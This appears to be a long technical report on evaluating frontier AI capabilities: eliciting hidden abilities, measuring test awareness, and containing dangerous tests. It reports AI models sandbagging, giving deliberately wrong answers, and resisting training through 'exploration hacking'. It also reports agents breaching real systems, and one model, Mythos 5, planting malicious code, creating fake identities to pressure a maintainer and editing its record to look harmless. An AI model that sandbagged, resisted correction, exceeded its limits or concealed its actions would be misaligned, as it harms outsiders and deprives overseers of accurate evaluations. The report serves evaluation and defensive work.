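Other refusals look like mistakes. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on hazardous biology, and some models knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid disclosing harmful information. An evaluator who counted only explicit refusals would have concluded that those models didn't know the right answers.

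Poor prompting and sandbagging are hard to tell apart because the same remedy often works for both. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model studied, but it also improved some honest models. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model passes a capability threshold doesn't need to identify the cause, since the model has the ability either way. The cause matters much more for the rest of the evaluation, because a model that sandbagged on one task may have done so on others.

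### Four methods, from cheapest to most expensive

| Method | Access needed | What an improvement shows | How to check that the ability isn't new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version without refusals | Black-box, if the developer supplies one | Refusals were hiding the ability | Compare scores on ordinary benchmarks, which should hardly change |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Black-box | A user with the right prompt could get the same result | Make sure that the examples don't contain the solution |
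| Fine-tuning on related tasks | Grey-box | Someone who can train the model can reach this level | Use few examples, test on different tasks and train a control model |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | White-box, or help from the developer | The model can reach this level with practice | See whether it sometimes succeeded before training, and test on different tasks |

The access levels follow Charnock and colleagues, except the one for reinforcement learning, which they don't list separately. Reinforcement learning usually needs white-box access because the evaluator has to set the training objective.

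Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that developers can use the same refusal-free version of a model to test many capabilities. Wallace and colleagues made such a version of gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its scores on general science questions. Evaluators should ask for evidence that general scores held up, because careless retraining can damage a model and make it look less capable than it is. Removing refusals does little about sandbagging. For example, it didn't restore the hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues' models.

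When evaluators give a model worked examples, it is hard to know how much help is too much. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it does the task well when asked, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. In a test of translating French words, a prompt asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. In a test of lateral movement, an evaluator could reasonably include a solved example from another network with different flaws, but not the route through the test network.

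Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates a set of good answers, which may not exist for tasks beyond human ability. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring approaches more likely. This requires a way to score attempts but no example solutions, and it usually takes far more computation.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that knowing whether a model was trained by imitation or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether the training created an ability or brought out an existing one. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

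### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

The minimum check is to test the model on tasks held out of its training. If a model trained on 30 solved networks improves only on those 30, it has memorised them. If it also improves on networks with different flaws, it has a more general skill, but it may have learned that skill in training rather than had it beforehand.

The amount of training needed is more informative. A single example can be enough when the model already has the ability and only has to learn what the evaluators want. Donoway, Joren and colleagues note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example shows the model which one is wanted. Learning an unfamiliar subject usually takes many examples.

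Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measurement, **excess description length**, or EDL. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how surprising it finds the right answer, in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that answer). If *ℓ*ᵢ is the surprise at example *i*, *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the finished model's average surprise on new questions, then:

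EDL = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − *nL*

Suppose two models train on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits. The first model's surprise is 2 bits on the first question, 1 bit on the second and 0.2 bits from then on, so its EDL is 1.8 + 0.8, or 2.6 bits. The second model's surprise falls steadily over all 100 questions, so its EDL is about 90 bits. The two models score the same as each other both before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already and the second probably learned it.

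There is no universal cut-off between the two. A low EDL can also mean that there was little to learn. The figure depends on the training procedure, so evaluators should keep the procedure fixed. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model quickly learns the answer format, which can look like a jump in ability, so they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Experiments suggest that very small changes can bring out abilities a model doesn't otherwise show. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, can close up to half of a performance gap. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits of information, sometimes from one example, can produce much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability.

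A control model helps evaluators tell whether training taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had. Suppose training on 50 examples raises a model's success rate on held-out lateral-movement tasks from 5% to 45%, and the same training raises a similar model without the ability from 5% to 12%. Teaching might then account for about 7 points of the first model's 40-point gain. But the first model may learn faster in general, which the evaluator can check by training both models on an unrelated skill that neither has. If the first model also improves much more on that skill, the comparison is much weaker evidence of a hidden ability.

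Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of control in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, though they look for hidden behaviours rather than capabilities. They train only a small share of the adjustable parameters, so that a model can learn to show a behaviour it already has but struggles to learn a new one. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the score for this behaviour that training all of them did. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which those researchers had not found, it produced 0%. The share matters a lot, because training too many parameters hides the difference and training too few teaches the model nothing. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

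The distinction between latent and new abilities matters because someone with little data or money may be able to bring out a latent one. But a new ability can still be dangerous if teaching it to the model takes little data or money.

### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Natural cases of hidden ability are hard to study because nobody knows in advance what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

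For programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords. But models trained on a weaker model's answers often fell well short of their own hidden ability, though they outperformed the weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues see this as a weakness in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

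Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a good answer to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on password-locked models, such as putting examples in the prompt, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations. According to Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

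A password lock is a simple rule added to a model that was trained to do the task well, so these results may be too optimistic about natural cases. In a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models with a lock built in from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given the lock later.

Developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, which researchers call unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. They used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of a Llama 3 model with little apparent knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried 11 attacks on them. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or activations.

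| Model, best version for each method | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning by ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearning by RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning by TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the RR model had almost none of the tested knowledge. TAR seems to hold up best, but it impaired the model's fluency in writing.

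Although some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, relearning the subject from them is unlikely to explain most of the recovery. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI applied these ideas to a release decision in August 2025. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

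For biology, they trained the model not to refuse requests and used reinforcement learning in which it could browse the web. The data included public and internal question sets, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. Scores rose substantially on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold, it scored one point higher on one of four internal tests and lower on the others.

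Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 completed any attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones at least once.

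OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. This result is much better evidence than the refusing model's score of zero. The work is probably the most useful published example of how to test a model before releasing its weights.

The test by Wallace and colleagues was not quite a worst case, however, because they used fairly simple harnesses and small training sets and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. Most of the failures in hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which a better harness might reduce. The researchers also didn't give the other downloadable models in their comparison the same training, so they underestimated what an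 attacker could already get from those models. This errs on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was.

### Models that resist training

Reinforcement learning depends on the model occasionally succeeding. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores the same, there is nothing to reinforce. In a group of 16 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 56% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.6% for a model that succeeds once in 1,000.

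A model could prevent reinforcement learning from recovering an ability by never trying the approaches that work, which Jang and colleagues call **exploration hacking**. To test whether this works, they trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on purpose, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning.

One version wrote faulty programs whenever a task mentioned software that safety evaluators often use. It passed about 20% of the tests on those tasks and about 65% on others. Reinforcement learning barely raised the 20% pass rate when the original training had been thorough, but raised it considerably when that training had been brief. On multiple-choice biology questions, a version that tried to pick any wrong answer improved from 25% to over 50% correct. A version that usually picked the shortest answer didn't improve, probably because its attempts at a question were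 often identical.

A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is more convincing if the same procedure works on a similar model that has the ability. Awarding partial credit also helps, because attempts that all fail can still get different scores. Jang and colleagues found that resistance to training was harder to maintain on tasks with several tests per problem.

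Fine-tuning on correct answers worked where reinforcement learning had failed, because the model doesn't have to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one. On the programming tasks, about 100 training steps restored even the most resistant version to its full ability. The demonstrations came from a smaller model and were filtered for good performance, which suggests that evaluators may not need a stronger model to restore abilities they suspect a model is hiding. For the most dangerous tasks, though, evaluators may have no correct answers to train on.

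Jang and colleagues trained these models to resist, so they also tested whether frontier models would resist without special training. When the prompt explained the training, encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a way to underperform, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Models told only that they were in training rarely engaged in exploration hacking.

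Exploration hacking was more common when 12 models discovered the information in files. An AI judge classified 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about resisting training but mostly don't act on it. That seems fair for the prompt experiments, but 17.9% is too high to dismiss, even in an artificial setting. Evaluators also need to repeat the test on newer models, since these were leading models from 2025 or earlier.

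### Does it matter that ordinary users can't do this?

People who use a model through a website can't change its weights, and few have a million dollars to spend on computing. This is a good reason to be careful when interpreting a hosted model's results on tests that require either. Che and colleagues' ELM model scored 38% under the best prompt attack and 71% after tampering, so the higher figure would greatly overstate what today's users could get from it.

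The objection fails once a developer releases the weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards survive tampering, says that fine-tuning is increasingly accessible and that the best downloadable models are only several months behind closed ones. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and thieves could steal any model's weights.

Prompting techniques will also improve, and fine-tuning gives some indication of what they might achieve. Che and colleagues tested 65 models and found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. When the prompt attacks came from a private collection at Britain's AI Security Institute, the better fine-tuning attack did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

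The objection also doesn't apply to sandbagging. In that case, evaluators train the model to find out what it can already do, and the model can stop underperforming without a user's help.

How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities remains unsettled. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests roughly matching what a motivated attacker would do, and says that trying to exceed this is probably too conservative. It also warns that someone may discover a better technique after release and show that the model lacked adequate safeguards. If the model is hosted, the developer can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing it, so testing a version that doesn't refuse, with good prompts and modest fine-tuning, may be enough for most releases. A developer can't recall downloaded weights, so before publishing them it should train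 the model as hard as a well-funded attacker could and require the result to fall well below the threshold.

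## Making tests realistic without endangering real systems

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so evaluators have good reason to make tests look like real work. The easiest way is to use real systems, such as the open internet, working accounts and public software projects. But a model that goes beyond its task can then harm people outside the test. In 2026, several models acted against real people and organisations during tests.

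### How recognising a test distorts the result

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. It spoils a capability test only if the model holds back because of it. Evaluators often tell a model that a hacking task is a challenge, and if the model then breaks in, it clearly has the ability.

Tests of propensity are more fragile because a model's awareness of being tested can distort the results in either direction, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack targets it would leave alone in reality, so misconduct looks more common than it is. Misconduct can also be underestimated, because a model may behave unusually well if it suspects that someone is checking its conduct.

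### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag when told that high scores could trigger unlearning or block its deployment. In one version, the model could avoid this by scoring below 50%, but it still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind. GPT-5, from 2025, did sandbag to avoid losing capabilities, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

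However, in 52% of the samples with this incentive, GPT-5.5's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. In some, it explicitly called the task a sandbagging test. The figure was 0% for counterfactual samples, which lacked the incentive. The incentive therefore probably made GPT-5.5 suspect a test, and that suspicion may be why it answered correctly.

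The other 48% of samples showed no clear signs of test awareness, which limits how much awareness can explain. Only 0.4% of all answers were wrong, so even if every wrong answer came from these samples, the model still got about 99.2% of them right. Awareness could explain the whole result only if the model recognised the test in most of these samples without writing so. Reasoning traces can't rule that out, but the model's activations might show it.

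The result is decent evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag on these questions. It is much weaker evidence about long hacking tasks, where a deliberate mistake is easier to disguise, or about incentives that the model discovers for itself. Jang and colleagues left information about training in files for models to find. A sandbagging test could introduce its incentive the same way to make it less conspicuous.

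### Looking for sandbagging in the pattern of answers

Evaluators can also look for sandbagging without knowing what the model noticed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method behind FUSE's knowledge score to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The method accounts for each question's difficulty, so it can show when a model misses questions that models with similar total scores get right.

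Suppose a test has ten easy questions of difficulty −2 and ten hard ones of difficulty 2, each with four options. Under the FUSE formula, a model of ability 0 would get about 9.1 easy questions and 3.4 hard ones right, for a total of 12.5. A much stronger model could get the same total by deliberately missing questions at random, but it would then get about six of each kind right. A model of ability 0 would get six or fewer easy questions right less than 1% of the time.

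Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the method can detect naive sandbagging and cases where a company has changed the model behind an online service. A model that imitated a weaker one, as Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models to do, would produce a much more ordinary pattern than naive sandbagging does. The benchmarks also mostly measure how strictly models refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm in context, so researchers still need to show that the method works on tests of dangerous capabilities.

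This approach is worth trying because it costs little. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut costs by 97–99%. An evaluator looking for sandbagging should probably use more than ten, because odd patterns are harder to see in a short test.

### What newer models notice

Järviniemi and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured awareness in eight recent models. They created 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. Another AI model simulated the environment. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, which encouraged shortcuts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated third party, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

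| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
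| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 5.5's result is more reassuring, because it mostly stopped after judging an attack out of scope or harmful. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is hard to interpret because the model usually stated, correctly, that its surroundings were fake. Its attacks still broke the task's rules, since the outside targets were off limits even within the simulation.

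Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The 2% may miss suspicions that the model didn't write down, and the 45% may include suspicions that the question prompted. More recent Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were much more aware of the test on both measures. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether those models are better aligned or better at recognising alignment tests.

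A clean result is also weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. If a model attacks in none of 100 runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that its attack rate under those conditions is below 3%. But if it suspected a test in 70 of those runs, only 30 might resemble ordinary use, and zero attacks in 30 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 9.5% at the same confidence level. Evaluators should report both upper limits.

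METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol doing substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

### Making a test harder to recognise

In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. According to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research, despite initial countermeasures. Any model tested in that sandbox might have found the same clues.

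Simulated tools can also reveal that a scenario is a test, because an AI model that invents their output will make mistakes that real software wouldn't. For example, a language model would struggle to fake a mathematically valid security certificate, and in one of Järviniemi and colleagues' challenges, Claude Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's certificate was valid.

Evaluators can make several changes, each of which needs its own check:

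| Change | Clue it removes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names, old logs and personal accounts from the sandbox | Who is running the test | Let an agent explore the sandbox, then ask it who owns it |
| Run real software on an isolated network | Mistakes in invented tool output | Count how often the model states that its results are fabricated |
| Start from a lightly edited record of real work | A backstory that is too tidy | Mix in unedited records and see whether the model can tell them apart |
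| Use the same interface and instructions as the released product | An unfamiliar setting | Compare how often the model suspects a test here and in ordinary use |
| Make the temptation one detail among many | An obvious trap | Remove the temptation and see whether suspicion falls, as it did in Apollo's test |

Evaluators need to compare how often a model suspects a test during test runs and during ordinary use, because some models say they are in a simulation even when they aren't. If a model suspects a test in 30% of test runs and 25% of real sessions, the test is fairly hard to recognise. If it suspects a test in only 2% of real sessions, something in the test is making it recognisable.

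All these checks depend partly on what the model writes or how it answers questions. If evaluators keep only the scenarios in which the model expresses the least suspicion, they may select those in which it notices the test but doesn't mention it. They can reduce this risk by also checking whether the model behaves differently when they add an obvious sign of a test, such as a label.

### Tests that reached real systems

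In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. The agent got in with a malicious dataset, gained wider permissions and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. It took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

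In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Tests that weaken a model's own safeguards should therefore still include monitoring from outside the model. OpenAI's plans include stronger network protections for its research systems, confined code execution, regular automated security testing and monitoring of models' reasoning traces.

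Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during an outside partner's hacking evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

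UK AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, because it wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters. Across 122 runs with seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

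In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

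The institute identifies several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. But the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the right instructions. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, because the evaluators had not seen a need to say so to models with alignment training. Monitoring was also slow. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July only because general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. It then stopped every run within about an hour.

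Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The 21% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, even in similar tests.

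### The October replay

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the incident without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model would rely on just before it submitted the malicious code, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

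With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Explicit limits are worth stating, but an instruction that failed in 12% of samples can't be the main protection for real people.

Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the mismatch between answers and actions was much less clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be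 reliable.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards completing tasks contributes to it, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

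A model's claim that "this is only a simulation" is a weak excuse for misconduct in a test, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

### Containing the next test

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

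- **Internet access:** Evaluators must now justify giving a model access, which used to be standard in cyber tests. More precise network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring:** A monitor designed for the evaluation watches each run and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design:** Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the model can solve the task by the intended route.

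These changes follow the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The institute also scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian government gives similar advice to organisations that test models' hacking abilities. The advice applies especially where a model can run code or use networks and credentials, or where evaluators have reduced its safeguards. Before testing, organisations should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should give the agent as few permissions as possible and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke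 quickly. They should also rehearse an emergency shutdown, fix the weaknesses they find and learn from past incidents. The government warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and Mythos 5's behaviour in the replay supports that warning.

The incidents suggest four quick checks before a run:

- Try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox. This could have exposed the error behind Anthropic's incidents.
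- Have a person or a script solve the task by the intended route, using only the information in the prompt.
- Stage a harmless action that breaks the rules, and time how long it takes the monitor to stop the run.
- Delete any accounts, files and messages that earlier runs created.

None of these checks shows that the sandbox itself would contain the model. In the institute's incident, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, but the agents already had internet access. An evaluator who removes that access should also test whether the model can escape, which the institute's SandboxEscapeBench measures.

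### Deciding how realistic a test needs to be

Evaluators can avoid much of the danger by leaving out realism that they don't need. As with the threat list, the decision comes first. France's national institute for AI evaluation also advises evaluators with limited resources to ask what results would change the next step, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. An evaluator can then work out what the test environment should contain:

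1. Write down the claim that the decision-maker needs.
2. List the features of the real setting that the threat depends on, and leave out the rest.
3. For each feature on the list, look for a copy or substitute that can't affect outsiders.
4. If there is no adequate substitute, consider the worst that the model could do with the real thing. Leave it out if outsiders could be harmed.
5. Record which claim the test can no longer support.

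| Feature | When the threat requires it | Safer substitute | Claim lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | The attacker would look up flaws or download tools | Local copies of selected software and documents | How well the model does with everything available online |
| Public services | The attack passes through a software supplier | A private copy of the service | Whether the attack would get past the real service's checks |
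| People to deceive | The attacker must win someone's trust | Consenting volunteers or simulated staff | How often it would work on people who aren't expecting a test |
| Defenders | Success means avoiding detection | A security team that watches the test network | Whether the target's own staff would notice |
| Working logins | The attacker starts with some access | Temporary accounts that work only in the test network | Very little, if the permissions match |
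| A model that suspects nothing | The claim is about what the model does unprompted | The least recognisable test available, with awareness measured | How often the model would misbehave in ordinary use |

The insider test, for example, needs internal machines, an employee's login, ordinary security software and someone watching for alarms. It doesn't need real colleagues or public websites, and local copies can supply the tools the developer would download. A closed network can therefore provide most of what the official needs.

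Leaving out part of a real environment changes what a test's results show. Success without internet access, as the Astra models achieved on Zero Energy, is at least as impressive as success with it, but failure is less reassuring because access might have helped. If a test has no defenders, the model has an easier task, so failing it is more reassuring and succeeding shows less about real attacks.

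Evaluators can therefore start with the most contained version of the test that includes the main obstacles. If the model passes the threshold there, they don't need to give it internet access. If it fails, they can add one feature at a time, starting with the safest, as long as the result could still change the decision. If the only feature left would endanger outsiders, they should stop and tell the official that the test can't rule out the model succeeding with that feature, so that the official can require safeguards.

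## Looking inside the model: access and methods

GPT-5.5 may have recognised Apollo Research's sandbagging test without writing so in its reasoning trace. Its activations might show whether it did.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These lists are the model's activations. A model with 80 layers produces 80,000 lists when it reads a 1,000-token prompt, and an evaluator who examines the last token at one layer sees one of them. Evaluators inspect only some layers, tokens or features (patterns that a tool has learned to pick out) and don't get a full account of how the model reached its output.

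Partial inspection can still help with four questions about a capability test. In the insider example, they might arise like this:

- Did the model recognise the test? It stopped early, and the network looked artificial.
- Did it recall the answer or work it out? It found the flaw at once, and the flaw is a published one.
- Does it hold knowledge it didn't use? It read a file containing a password and never tried the password.
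- Was it suppressing a response? It wrote a faulty command although it may have known the right one.

The answers help to explain a score. Evaluators still need the test itself to find out what the model can do.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to study it. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

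| Level | Added access to the model | Added information | Time | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, raw reasoning traces, helpful-only versions, versions from earlier in training, and a switch for the safety filters | The system prompt, topics included in or excluded from the training data, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
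| AL2 | Fine-tuning on chosen data, control over how the model picks its next word, the probabilities of its output words, and the filters' responses | Settings for tools, and the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and the filters, and training towards any objective | The contents of the training data, the design of the harness, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

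Gradients measure how much a small change to each internal number would change the output.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three terms in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

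An evaluator who wants to read activations should request them explicitly. Charnock and colleagues include some activations in their general description of grey-box access but omit them from the list for AL2, so two parties could agree on grey-box access with different expectations about whether it includes activations.

Whether activations belong at the experimental level is disputed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should get them by default wherever they could reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also argues for parity, meaning outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators. Apollo Research does this work, so it would benefit from wider access. But the case for parity is strong, because a developer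 that has used a method internally has shown that it is feasible and worth the effort.

Evaluators may not need access to every hidden layer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) increase access in steps, from text to word probabilities and then to hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. When they tested detectors on the same kind of lie the detectors were trained on, most of the improvement came from adding that first hidden layer. A developer reluctant to grant AL3 could start by offering one or two layers.

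### Giving access without handing over the weights

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends a prompt and a layer number, and the server returns the activations. The evaluator can also send a change to the model's internal state, and the server returns the text the altered model writes. Alternatively, evaluators can work at the developer's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, which are isolated digital environments for analysing sensitive information with less risk of exposing it.

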